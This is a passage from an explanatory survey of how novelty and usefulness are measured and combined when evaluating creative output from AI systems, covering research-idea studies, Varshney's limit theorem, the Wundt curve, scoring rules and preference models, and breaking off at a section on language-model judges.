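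Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a proof that passes establishes the theorem as stated in the checker's language. This would be enough to measure usefulness in mathematics if usefulness only meant proving true statements.

Many leading mathematicians think that usefulness in mathematics means more than solving problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Tao had raised the issue at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*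 (2026), he said that the field needs to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, made a similar point in a 1994 essay quoted by Collas (2026): "What we are producing is human understanding."

Solving a famous problem used to be a fairly good proxy for understanding, because the people who solved it had to understand their solution and could explain it to others. The proxy is weaker now that a machine can produce a correct proof that nobody understands. Goodhart's law applies here even though proof checkers are unusually reliable at determining whether a proof is valid.

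The medallists' argument applies less well when people mainly need to know whether a statement is true. An engineer who relies on a theorem about the stability of a bridge may not care why it holds. The same proof can therefore be very useful to the engineer but of little use, at first, to a mathematician who wanted an explanation, though even a proof that nobody understands yet can give mathematicians something to study.

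### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Another option is to wait and see how people respond to an artefact. Jordanous and colleagues treat cultural value as a belief that a community produces together, and they looked for signs of it in follows, likes and comments on the music-sharing website SoundCloud. Their early results show that someone must still choose whose reactions count. They wanted to focus on musicians who both follow others and are followed, but when they ranked 1,500 users by number of followers, an account named Justin Timberlake that followed nobody came 20th. Follows also accumulate slowly and are given to musicians rather than tracks, so they reveal little about a new track.

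Two studies of research ideas test this more directly by comparing experts' ratings of proposals with ratings of the finished work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language technology researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, of which only about 200 remained per topic after it removed near-duplicates. The study used the system's 49 top-ranked proposals and another 49 that one of the study's researchers picked from its output.

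A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each proposal. On a scale from 1 to 10, the ideas written by experts averaged 4.86 for novelty. The system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.62 and the hand-picked ones 5.78, both significantly higher. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness and slightly lower for feasibility, but these differences were not significant. The experts who wrote ideas may not have submitted their best work, since 37 of them thought of their idea during the study.

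The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility, so they seem to have mostly rewarded ideas that sounded interesting. They also agreed poorly with each other. When half the reviewers picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half's scores matched those choices 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

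For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned proposals, 19 from experts and 24 from an AI system. They spent an average of 103 hours on each, without knowing where it came from, and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

| Average score | Expert ideas, proposal | Expert ideas, finished work | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished work |
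|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures when judged as proposals, but lower on all four when judged as finished projects. Their scores fell significantly more than the experts' did. The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better, because none of the differences between the finished projects was significant when each idea counted once.

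Chance probably explains part of the fall. The 24 AI proposals in the second study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of AI proposals averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 expert proposals had scored 4.83, below their full set's average of 5.10. Because reviewers agreed so little, a second round of ratings would probably have moved both groups back towards those averages even without any experiments. With the full-set averages in place of these scores, the AI ideas still fall by more than the expert ideas, but the difference shrinks from 1.8 points to about one.

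The reviews suggest a reason for the rest of the gap. People who rated the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while those who rated the papers could see whether it had. The paper raters also noticed weaknesses that were hard to see in a plan, such as high costs and missing comparisons with existing methods. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

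The AI ideas' novelty score also fell by a full point, although the researchers had kept the proposed methods the same. The second group of reviewers could compare the ideas with more recent papers, but this was also true for the experts' ideas, whose novelty score hardly changed. Reviewers probably find an idea less novel once they know it doesn't work well, so even novelty ratings can depend on usefulness.

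The proposal scores barely predicted which projects would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was 0.16 for expert ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and disagreement among reviewers would have made any real relationship look weaker. Because the studies cover only prompting methods and a model from 2024, they are better evidence about the limits of rating proposals than about what current models can do.

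### Which measure detects what

The candle stand made from a brick shows how the measures differ. Each can detect something about the idea that a faster measure would miss, but the time required rises steeply. A formula can score a million ideas quickly, whereas carrying out 43 research ideas took experts more than 4,000 hours.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
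| Formula for the artefact | Whether a picture of the candle stand is orderly or complex | Whether the candles would fall over |
| Domain model | That a brick is heavy, flat and fireproof, if the model includes weight, shape and materials | Anything the model leaves out, such as wax dripping onto the table |
| Test that can be run | Whether the candles stay upright for an evening | Whether anybody wants a brick on the dinner table |
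| Later outcome | Whether people who try the candle stand keep using it | Whether other people would like it, or whether an idea that nobody has tried is worth trying |

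## Whether more novelty must mean less usefulness

A brick used as a candle stand is both new and practical, but one example doesn't show how often the two qualities conflict. Researchers who write of a trade-off may mean three different things. The strongest claim is that no program could maximise both. A weaker claim is that the output of current programs becomes less useful when it is made more novel, which might not be true of better programs. The third claim is about taste, that people may enjoy moderate novelty but dislike more of it, even in something that works well.

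### A limit on combining known parts

The strongest claim rests on a theorem in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), by the engineer Lav Varshney, who also worked on Chef Watson. Varshney derives a limit on how novel an artefact can be at a given level of quality when it combines known parts, as a dish combines ingredients. His main measure of novelty is Bayesian surprise, which here is the relative entropy between the statistics of the known artefacts before and after the new one is added.

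Suppose a small cookbook mentions tomato ten times, cheese six times, strawberry three times and anchovy once, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A new dish of tomato and anchovy changes the counts to 11, 6, 3 and 2 out of 22. Its novelty is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.273) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.136) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.091) ≈ 0.019 bits

The table gives the novelty of all six possible pairs, along with invented ratings for quality.

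| New dish | Novelty (thousandths of a bit) | Quality (0 to 10) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and cheese | 2.0 | 9 | yes |
| Tomato and strawberry | 6.5 | 5 | no |
| Cheese and strawberry | 8.5 | 7 | no |
| Tomato and anchovy | 18.8 | 8 | yes |
| Cheese and anchovy | 20.8 | 4 | yes |
| Strawberry and anchovy | 25.2 | 1 | yes |

Tomato and anchovy beats cheese and strawberry on both novelty and quality, so a cook who cares only about those two measures has no reason to serve cheese and strawberry. The dishes that no other dish beats in this way form the Pareto front. A cook serving a dish on the front can gain novelty only by giving up quality.

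Varshney's limit resembles the capacity-cost curve of information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given average cost, such as transmitting power. For a simple noisy radio channel, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits per transmission. A power ratio of 3 allows one bit, 15 allows two and 63 allows three, so each extra bit takes roughly four times as much power. In the creative version, the program pays for novelty with quality:

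*S*(*Q*) = the highest average novelty of any way of choosing dishes whose average quality is at least *Q*

If *Q* is 9, the program must always choose tomato with cheese, for a novelty of 2.0 thousandths of a bit. If *Q* is 8.5, it can alternate between tomato with cheese and tomato with anchovy, for an average novelty of 10.4. Lowering *Q* from 9 to 8 raises novelty by about 17 thousandths of a bit, but lowering it further, to 1, adds only about 6 more.

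Varshney found that the limit depends directly on how mature the field is. In a cookbook ten times as long with the same proportions, tomato and anchovy would be about a sixtieth as novel, because one more dish would hardly change the statistics. He also extended the result to audiences with different tastes and to programs that have to estimate quality from samples.

### What the limit assumes

Part of this result would hold for any two properties of a dish, even its price and its weight. Raising the required quality can only remove dishes from the list, so the highest novelty among the remaining dishes can never rise. Whether novelty and quality conflict depends on the quality ratings. If diners gave strawberry and anchovy a 10, it would be the best dish on both measures and the curve would be flat. A conflict is likely in cooking because cooks have spent centuries finding good combinations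 and making them familiar, but that follows from the history of cooking and not from the mathematics.

The calculation also holds the ingredients, methods and audience fixed. If a cook found a way to cure anchovies that made them go well with strawberries, the ratings would change and the front would move. Averages can also hide terrible dishes, because a program can offset them with excellent ones, but this doesn't help the diners who are served the terrible ones.

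Even where novelty and usefulness do conflict, a program has to give up one to gain more of the other only once it has reached the front. A program that keeps proposing cheese and strawberry can improve on both measures by switching to tomato and anchovy. Nobody knows how far a story generator is from its front, because finding out would mean comparing all the stories it could write. Even for recipes, Varshney and colleagues put the number of possibilities for a particular dish and regional style at more than 10^24.

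Novelty and usefulness can seem to conflict just because works with both are rare. Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, argue that novel, valuable artefacts are generally too sparse for a program to find by searching for them directly. If one text in a thousand were very useful, one in a thousand were very novel, and the two qualities were unrelated, only one in a million would be both. A program could search for years without finding one, even though neither quality made the other harder to achieve.

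The definition of surprise also matters. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) define it as the change in how useful an idea seems once someone has tried it. By that definition, the candle stand is surprising because it works better than people expected, so its surprise depends on its usefulness. In *To surprise and inform*, an earlier paper on communication, Varshney (2013) found no significant trade-off between information and surprise for a sender who must limit surprise to avoid distracting people, but did find one for a sender who tries to maximise both to attract attention.

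### Can strict requirements lead to surprise?

Zou and Xu (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Calibrated Surprise*. They argue that when a choice in a story has to suit the characters, plot, theme and wording at once, very few choices qualify, and readers would not have predicted them. In one of their examples, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective insults a film star because he mistakes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star. The audience makes the same mistake, but it is one that follows from earlier scenes about a ring of such prostitutes and from the detective's ignorance of Hollywood.

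They express the idea as mutual information:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*X* is the writer's choice and *Y* is everything that constrains it. *H*(*X*) is a reader's uncertainty about the choice before knowing the constraints, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Zou and Xu claim that as *H*(*X*|*Y*) falls towards zero, *H*(*X*) "rises automatically", so a choice that fits perfectly must also be surprising.

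This step is wrong, as a simple case shows. A character in a story has to get past a locked door. Readers think there is a 90% chance that she will unlock it, a 9% chance that she will break it down and a 1% chance that she will walk through it, which makes *H*(*X*) about 0.52 bits. If she turns out to have the key and plenty of time, she will unlock the door. If she turns out to be a ghost without a key, she will walk through it. Either fact removes all the uncertainty but leaves *H*(*X*) unchanged, because *H*(*X*) measures readers' uncertainty before they learned the fact. Both choices fit perfectly, even though unlocking the door has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and walking through it has 6.6.

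Zou and Xu would probably answer that the dull choice satisfies too few constraints. They make this criticism of the nineteenth-century "well-made play", which had a sound plot but hollow characters. But if only excellent writing counts as fully constrained, the link between constraint and excellence is true by definition. Their classification even has a category, "formulaic", for writing that is calibrated but unsurprising.

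A weaker version of their argument still holds, and it is compatible with Varshney's limit. Suppose a guest wants anchovies but cannot eat cheese. The only dishes left are tomato with anchovy and strawberry with anchovy. The highest available novelty is still 25.2, because adding a requirement cannot raise the maximum. But the average novelty of the available dishes rises from 13.6 to 22.0, and the novelty of the most familiar dish rises from 2.0 to 18.8. Ruling out the obvious answer can therefore make a conventional program's output much more novel, and the output is also useful if a good answer remains.

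Zou and Xu used a language model's word probabilities to estimate mutual information in 20 pairs of literary passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English. Each pair consisted of a high-quality passage and a deliberately degraded version of it, and the high-quality passage scored higher every time. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows only that the measure can detect damage to good writing. To test whether fit leads to surprise, they would need to compare excellent passages with competent but formulaic ones and measure fit and surprise separately.

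### What happens in present programs

The evidence on existing programs is mixed. The professional writers' annotations suggested that unusual wording reduces usefulness more in model text than in human text.

*CreativityNeuro* tests this more directly by making models more inventive and having people judge the results. Its method finds the internal weights that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and strengthens them. The paper applied this method to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. People then rated the uses that the original and altered models suggested for everyday objects, without knowing which was which.

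On average, the altered models' ideas scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise, but lower for utility. One altered model suggested hollowing out a book and adding strips of wood to make a giant marimba. Raters scored this idea 1.12 standard deviations above their own average for originality and 0.42 below their own average for utility.

The same pattern appeared among ideas from the unaltered models, where utility correlated at −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. A correlation of −0.49 means that originality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in utility, so many ideas could still do well on both. Part of the negative correlation may also come from the raters, if they share the bias against unfamiliar ideas that the running-shoe experiment suggested.

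The researchers also asked whether their method had improved the trade-off or only moved the models along it. They measured this by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible ratings that at least one idea matches or beats on every measure. With only two measures, this region is an area. If one idea scores 2 for originality and 8 for utility, and another scores 8 and 2, the area is 28. Adding an idea that scores 9 and 1 increases it only to 29, while adding one that scores 6 and 6 increases it to 44.

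The altered models' hypervolume was 15.2% larger, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18), so the method may have extended the front slightly or not at all. Hypervolume also depends on the best few ideas, which makes it a poor measure of typical ones. A useful further check would be to take ideas that people found equally original and compare the utility of those from altered and unaltered models.

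Novelty and usefulness may also conflict inside the models. The alteration lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about three percentage points, and trying to spare the weights that mattered for that test made the drop slightly larger. The researchers conclude that inventiveness and factual reasoning depend on the same weights, though they acknowledge that the way they selected weights could explain the result.

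Researchers can check the usefulness of a computer program without raters. In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,859 programming problems of two kinds. Some require code that combines different domains, such as data processing and graph algorithms. Others ban the methods used in earlier solutions. They count a solution as correct if it passes the tests, and measure its novelty by how much its embedding and short runs of characters differ from those of reference solutions.

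In one family of models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models solved more problems, but the novelty of their solutions fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn common patterns more thoroughly and so write more standard code. Increasing model size helped much more with combining domains than with working around bans. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped mainly with the bans.

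Wang and colleagues describe novelty and correctness as "largely orthogonal", or nearly independent, even though this looks like a trade-off. Their published averages support that description. Their creativity score is correctness multiplied by novelty, so dividing the average score by the share of correct programs gives the average novelty of the correct ones.

| Model and kind of problem | Correct programs | Novelty of all programs | Novelty of correct programs |
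|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, combining domains | 9.2% | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, combining domains | 36.4% | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, banned methods | 4.1% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, banned methods | 23.5% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Correct programs were more novel than average in two rows and less novel in the other two. This comparison is rough, because models solve easier problems more often and those may allow less variety. Still, Gemini had more correct programs and higher novelty than Qwen on each kind of problem. An evolutionary search for better prompts then raised Gemini's share of correct programs to 26.6% and its novelty to 0.69 on the problems with bans. These models therefore were not already on the front.

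Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Combinatorial Creativity*. They trained small language models on a network of invented concepts, then asked for a path between two concepts that used certain kinds of link and avoided others. They found a trade-off between novelty and utility that persisted as the models grew. But the task partly builds in this conflict, because a path had to obey the rules to be useful and counted as more novel if it was longer. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 81% of four-step paths correctly but only 60% of ten-step paths.

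A later version of the paper introduces KOMBINE, a benchmark that uses real concepts. 35 language models (including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1) and 75 people recruited online had to connect random pairs of concepts, such as photosynthesis and bread. They linked some pairs by a chain of facts and others by an analogy. For the rest, they had to find a structure that both concepts share and use it to invent a blend of the two. Language models judged whether the answers were valid.

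| Task | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

People scored lower overall than the models, mainly because fewer of their answers were valid. This doesn't show that people sacrificed usefulness for novelty. An invalid answer gets zero for both originality and utility, so someone with an original but mistaken idea gets the same score as someone who skips the question. Under this rule, the average originality score tends to rise with the share of valid answers, even if more original ideas are more often wrong. Comparing originality among valid answers alone would be fairer.

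KOMBINE is more informative about where models fail. When a model found a structure that fit both concepts, it described a coherent blend 97.1% of the time. In one failure, Claude Fable 5.1 was given photosynthesis and bread and proposed a porous mass whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes bread but not plants. At least one model found a valid structure for every pair, so the failures are better evidence that models have difficulty with abstraction than that novelty must reduce usefulness.

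### The Wundt curve

Even if novelty did not reduce usefulness, people might not want as much of it as possible. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) cites the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1960 theory that aesthetic pleasure is greatest at a middle level of novelty and complexity. The hump-shaped graph of this relationship is called the Wundt curve, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who had proposed a similar curve for the intensity of sensations.

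One way to produce the shape is to subtract a punishment for extreme novelty from a reward that begins at lower levels. With novelty *n* between 0 and 10, an example is

pleasure(*n*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − *n*)) − 1.5 / (1 + *e*^(7 − *n*))

This gives 0.12 for a novelty of 1, 0.70 for 5 and −0.32 for 9, so a very strange work scores lower than a dull one.

In the early 2000s, Rob Saunders and John Gero built a curve of this kind into simulated designers called curious agents. Each agent learned from the designs it had already seen, measured how much a new one differed from them, and used the curve to rate how interesting it was. Agents shared the designs they rated as interesting and gave credit to the designers. An agent whose work was too familiar or too strange for the others received little credit, even if it rated its own work highly. The simulations show how a community with these preferences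 might behave, but they are not evidence that people have them, because Saunders and Gero programmed them in.

The evidence from people is weak, partly because the curve can fit almost any result. If liking rises with novelty, a supporter can say that all the works were less novel than the peak, and if it falls, that they were all more novel. Eysenck's finding that liking increases with complexity would count against the curve only if he had known beforehand where the peak should be. Crowd ratings of poems showed no correlation between novelty and quality, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because correlation detects straight-line relationships and can be zero for a symmetrical hump.

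A middle peak might also reflect how much people can learn from a work, rather than a dislike of novelty. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory, which *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* also describes, something is interesting when it improves the observer's ability to predict. People learn nothing from a nursery rhyme they already know or from a string of random letters. The most interesting work for a particular person is then the one they can learn most from, and it changes as they learn.

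To test the Wundt curve properly, researchers would have to fix several levels of novelty in advance, use works of equal skill and clarity, and see whether each person's liking rises and then falls as novelty increases. Group averages would not be enough. If half the readers liked a novelty of 3 best and the other half preferred 7, the average could peak at 5, and a program that aimed for 5 would give no reader their preferred level of novelty.

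## Combining novelty and usefulness in one score

Suppose a program invents three ice creams. Tasters score each from 0 to 1 for novelty and for usefulness, here meaning how much they enjoy it. None of the three beats another on both scores, so all of them lie on the Pareto front. To choose one, the program needs a rule that combines the two scores into a single score.

| Ice cream | Novelty | Usefulness | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Novelty, if usefulness is at least 0.6 |
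|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Basil | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Caramel | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Anchovy has the highest average. Basil has the highest product and the highest harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum. Only caramel passes the quality gate in the last column.

The tasters' scores are the same under every rule, so the winner depends only on the rule, and each rule is a claim about what is valuable. The average treats an extra 0.1 of novelty as worth an extra 0.1 of enjoyment, even in an ice cream that hardly anyone can finish. The product gives more weight to a gain in whichever score is lower. A small gain in enjoyment is worth nearly five times as much as an equal gain in novelty for anchovy, but less than half as much for caramel. Under the gate, no amount of novelty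 can make up for usefulness below 0.6, and usefulness above 0.6 adds nothing to the score.

If novelty counts for less than 48% of the weighted average, the winner changes from anchovy to caramel. Basil, the compromise, can't win under any weights, because on a graph of the two scores it lies below the straight line between the other two.

A gate treats a usefulness of 0.59 the same as 0.01. *Creativity Is Optimal Novelty and Maximal Positive Affect* similarly objects that classing things as novel or not novel ignores degrees of novelty. But a gate may be closer to how people judge usefulness. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* points out that these judgments often have only two outcomes, because an idea either solves the problem or doesn't. Developers also build gates into training rewards.

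### How the scales affect the result

Multiplying novelty and usefulness scores only makes sense if a score of zero means none of the quality being rated. In *The power of emojis*, an experiment on how leaders write to their teams, coders rated advertising slogans from 1 to 7 for novelty and for usefulness, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. A slogan rated 7 for novelty and 1 for usefulness therefore scores 7, more than a slogan rated 3 for novelty and 2 for usefulness, which scores 6. Subtracting 1 from every rating, so that the scale runs from 0 to 6, would reverse the ranking, because the first slogan would score 0 and the second 2.

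The harmonic mean is also sensitive to scale. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to combine a quality score from a language model with the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n words) that were absent from the generator's training data. On a story-completion task, the same texts from one model had an average combined score of 0.27 with four-word runs and 0.74 with six-word runs. The model scored significantly higher than the dataset's reference stories (0.21) with four-word runs, but slightly lower than them (0.75) with six-word runs.

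### Preference models

Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several ways, have a theory of when adding scores is legitimate. Bhattacharjya (2016), in *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems*, applies it to creative work. He represents a person's preferences by a value function, which assigns higher numbers to artefacts the person likes better. With *N* for novelty and *Q* for quality, his term for usefulness, an additive value function is

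*v* = λ*N*^β + (1 − λ)*Q*^β

Here λ is the weight on novelty and β sets the curvature. The plain average has λ = 0.5 and β = 1. If β is 2, raising novelty from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than three times as much value as raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, which Bhattacharjya thinks is reasonable for creative artefacts. The multiplicative version is

*v* = *N*^β × *Q*^β

If λ, the weight on novelty, is 0.7, a completely novel but worthless artefact gets 0.7 from the additive function and 0 from the multiplicative one. Bhattacharjya suspects that value often comes from several qualities occurring together. He also describes copulas, more flexible functions that can keep the value low until both scores are high.

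With three or more attributes, adding scores is justified only under mutual preferential independence, which means that how a person trades some attributes against each other never depends on the levels of the rest. Bhattacharjya cites a study in which students wrote captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. Judges scored each caption for cleverness, humour and originality, and the researchers added the scores. He suggests that a judge might give up a lot of humour for more originality if the caption is clever, because cleverness also contributes to quality and can make up for the lost humour. If the caption isn't clever, its quality depends on humour alone, so the judge would give up less of it.

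The table below starts from a caption that scores 3 for both humour and originality. It shows how much humour the caption could lose in exchange for one more point of originality, under different rules, without lowering its combined score.

| Rule | Cleverness of 5 | Cleverness of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add all three scores | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply all three scores | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average cleverness and humour, then multiply by originality | 2 | 1 |

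Only the last rule behaves like Bhattacharjya's imagined judge, so his example counts against multiplying all three scores as much as against adding them. He had no data on how real judges make this trade-off, but his example shows that the order in which a rule combines scores can matter as much as whether it adds or multiplies them.

He also simulated what happens when a program uses the wrong weights or curvature. The program produced up to 20 artefacts with random novelty and quality and recommended the one with the highest plain average. The user's value function was also additive, but with a different λ or β. When either was far from the program's, the recommended artefact was worth about 10 to 12% less to the user than the best one available. For example, a user who cares only about quality could expect a value of 0.83 from the best of five artefacts, but about 0.74 from the one with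 the highest average.

Bhattacharjya reports a larger effect on the ranking of the whole list. The distance between the program's ranking and the user's (0 for the same order, 1 for the reverse) grew with the list's length and reached 0.4 to 0.5. These figures look too high. This distance is normally the share of pairs in the wrong order, and its expected value doesn't depend on the list's length. For the user who cares only about quality, it would be 0.25, which is still poor because a random order gets only half the pairs wrong.

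Errors could matter more in practice than in the simulation, because the simulation drew novelty and quality independently. When the two conflict, the averages are close together, as they are for the ice creams, and a small error in the weights can change which one ranks first.

### Which rule fits people's ratings

In *Computing the creativeness of amusing advertisements*, Burns (2014) multiplied surprise by meaning to score the creativity of rhymes advertising Burma-Shave shaving cream. In his model, an advertisement arouses readers by surprising them and pleases them when they find a meaning that resolves the surprise, so it needs both surprise and meaning. He had people rate the advertisements for surprise, meaning and creativity. Lamb and colleagues report that the product of surprise and meaning accounted for 70% of the variation in the creativity ratings.

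This is a good fit, but a sum might have fitted equally well. In *Not Quite Equal Odds*, two judges rated uses for objects on uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, then gave each use an overall creativity score. The sum of the three ratings correlated at 0.836 with the overall score, so it also accounted for 70% of the variation. The judges were told to let strength in one quality balance weakness in another, so their scores are not evidence that people naturally add. But the result shows that explaining a high percentage of the variation isn't enough to establish whether people add or multiply. Sums and products rank most artefacts similarly and differ mainly on lopsided ones, like the anchovy ice cream.

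Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*, compared rules directly. They asked 73 people to produce word associations, uses for objects and drawings, and then to rate their own and other responses for originality, adequacy and how much they liked them. Of the 12 rules the researchers tested, including a weighted average and a product, this one predicted liking best:

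liking = (α × originality^δ + (1 − α) × adequacy^δ)^(1/δ)

With equal weights, this formula gives the plain average when δ is 1 and the harmonic mean when δ is −1. As δ approaches 0, it ranks artefacts in the same order as the product. The average δ was 0.67, between averaging and multiplying, though with a wide margin of error (0.36 to 0.97). The average α was 0.44, so adequacy counted slightly more than originality. With these values, caramel scores 0.56, basil 0.54 and anchovy 0.48. The same rule and parameters worked for words, uses and drawings, but the parameters varied from person to person. People who put more weight on originality tended to report more creative activities and achievements.

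People seem to weigh novelty and usefulness differently when they rate how creative something is than when they rate how much they like it. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, note that a handful of studies found that novelty mattered more than usefulness in creativity ratings. *Are children really more creative than adults?* found the same when five experienced raters judged 670 uses for objects and 324 drawings. A scoring rule fitted to creativity ratings may therefore favour novelty more than the audience does when deciding what it likes.

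Boden's definition of creativity includes surprise as a third criterion, and a listening experiment tested whether it is needed. Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà (2023), in *The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, asked 43 people to imagine they were producing an album. Each heard 20 one-minute pieces of electronic music, without knowing that a program had composed them, and rated every piece from 1 to 6 for novelty, surprise and value. The researchers discarded the ratings of three participants who had scored repeated pieces very differently.

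The average rating for value was 4.12, significantly higher than for novelty (3.72) and surprise (3.86), which did not differ significantly from each other. Salamanca and colleagues conclude that novelty and value could be enough for judging unfinished work. But two ratings can have the same average without being interchangeable. If one piece scored 5 for novelty and 2 for surprise, and another scored 2 for novelty and 5 for surprise, the averages would match but the two ratings would rank the pieces in opposite orders. Participants also didn't rate overall creativity, so we can't tell from the experiment whether surprise helps predict it.

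### Implausible utility

Tsao and colleagues give surprise a larger role by multiplying an idea's final utility by how much people learned from trying it. They measure learning as the relative entropy between people's beliefs about the idea's utility before and after the trial, so it is large when a confident expectation turns out to be wrong. They call the ideal outcome "implausible utility", where an idea proves useful although informed people expected it to fail. One of their examples is continental drift, which scientists at first disbelieved and later accepted.

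Suppose that beliefs about utility follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 before the trial and 0.1 afterwards. The formula then gives these scores, using natural logarithms:

| Idea | Expected utility | Utility after trial | Learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as expected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Works unexpectedly | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.82 | 3.85 |
| Fails as expected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
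| Fails unexpectedly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.82 | 0.96 |

The unexpected success scores highest, as it should. But the unexpected failure scores almost four times as much as the idea that worked as expected, because the score caps utility at 1 and puts no limit on learning. An unexpected failure can teach researchers a lot, but a cook who wants a good dessert would prefer the idea that worked as expected.

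For choosing which ideas to try, Tsao and colleagues suggest a weighted version, utility^(1 − α) × learning^α, that gives learning more weight when the world is complex or changing fast. If α is 0.2, the reliable idea scores 0.67 and the unexpected failure scores 0.38. But the weighted version has to use predictions of utility and learning, and experts' ratings of research proposals barely predicted how the projects turned out.

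### When to keep two numbers

A program that must choose or rank artefacts without human help usually needs a single score, but people making the decision often learn more from two separate ones. Padmakumar and colleagues found that a larger version of the OLMo language model had higher combined scores than a smaller one on all three of their tasks, but for different reasons. On stories, average quality rose from 0.61 to 0.77 while originality hardly changed. On lines of poetry, originality, measured by five-word sequences, rose from 0.32 to 0.41 while quality fell very slightly, so a developer who saw only the combined scores might wrongly think that the larger model wrote better poetry.

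Separate scores also make errors in the ratings easier to find. In the experiment on divided attention, distracted participants rated ideas as more novel, but not more useful, than other participants did. A single creativity score would have risen without showing which judgment the distraction had affected. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, keeps originality, fluency and elaboration separate and has a safeguard that flags linguistically degraded text. This lets a developer reject broken writing without deciding how much originality would make up for it.

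Choosing a winner sometimes doesn't require a combined score. Bhattacharjya grouped Jordanous's ratings of three music programs into four scores and found that GenJam beat GAmprovising on all of them, so any rule that rewards higher scores would rank GenJam above GAmprovising. GenJam also beat Voyager on three scores and narrowly lost the fourth, with 0.55 to Voyager's 0.57. A rule would have to depend almost entirely on that fourth score to rank Voyager above GenJam.

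A developer who must use a single score can test the rule for combining novelty and usefulness before relying on it. Readers in *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* rated stories for originality, appropriateness and overall creativity, and a developer can use data of this kind to check how well a proposed rule predicts the overall rating. The most useful test cases are artefacts that the candidate rules rank differently. For example, asking the intended customers to choose between anchovy, basil and caramel ice cream would reveal more about the right rule than asking them to rate a hundred ice creams that are good or bad in every way.

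## Language models as judges of creative work

Human panels are slow and expensive, and a formula such as the Creativity Index measures only one property of a text. Many developers therefore have a language model read each artefact and rate it as a panel member would. Researchers call such a model an LLM (large language model) judge. It can rate thousands of stories in the time a panel needs for a few, and the developer can describe what to look for in ordinary sentences. Studies differ sharply on how well its ratings match people's.

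### Setting up a judge

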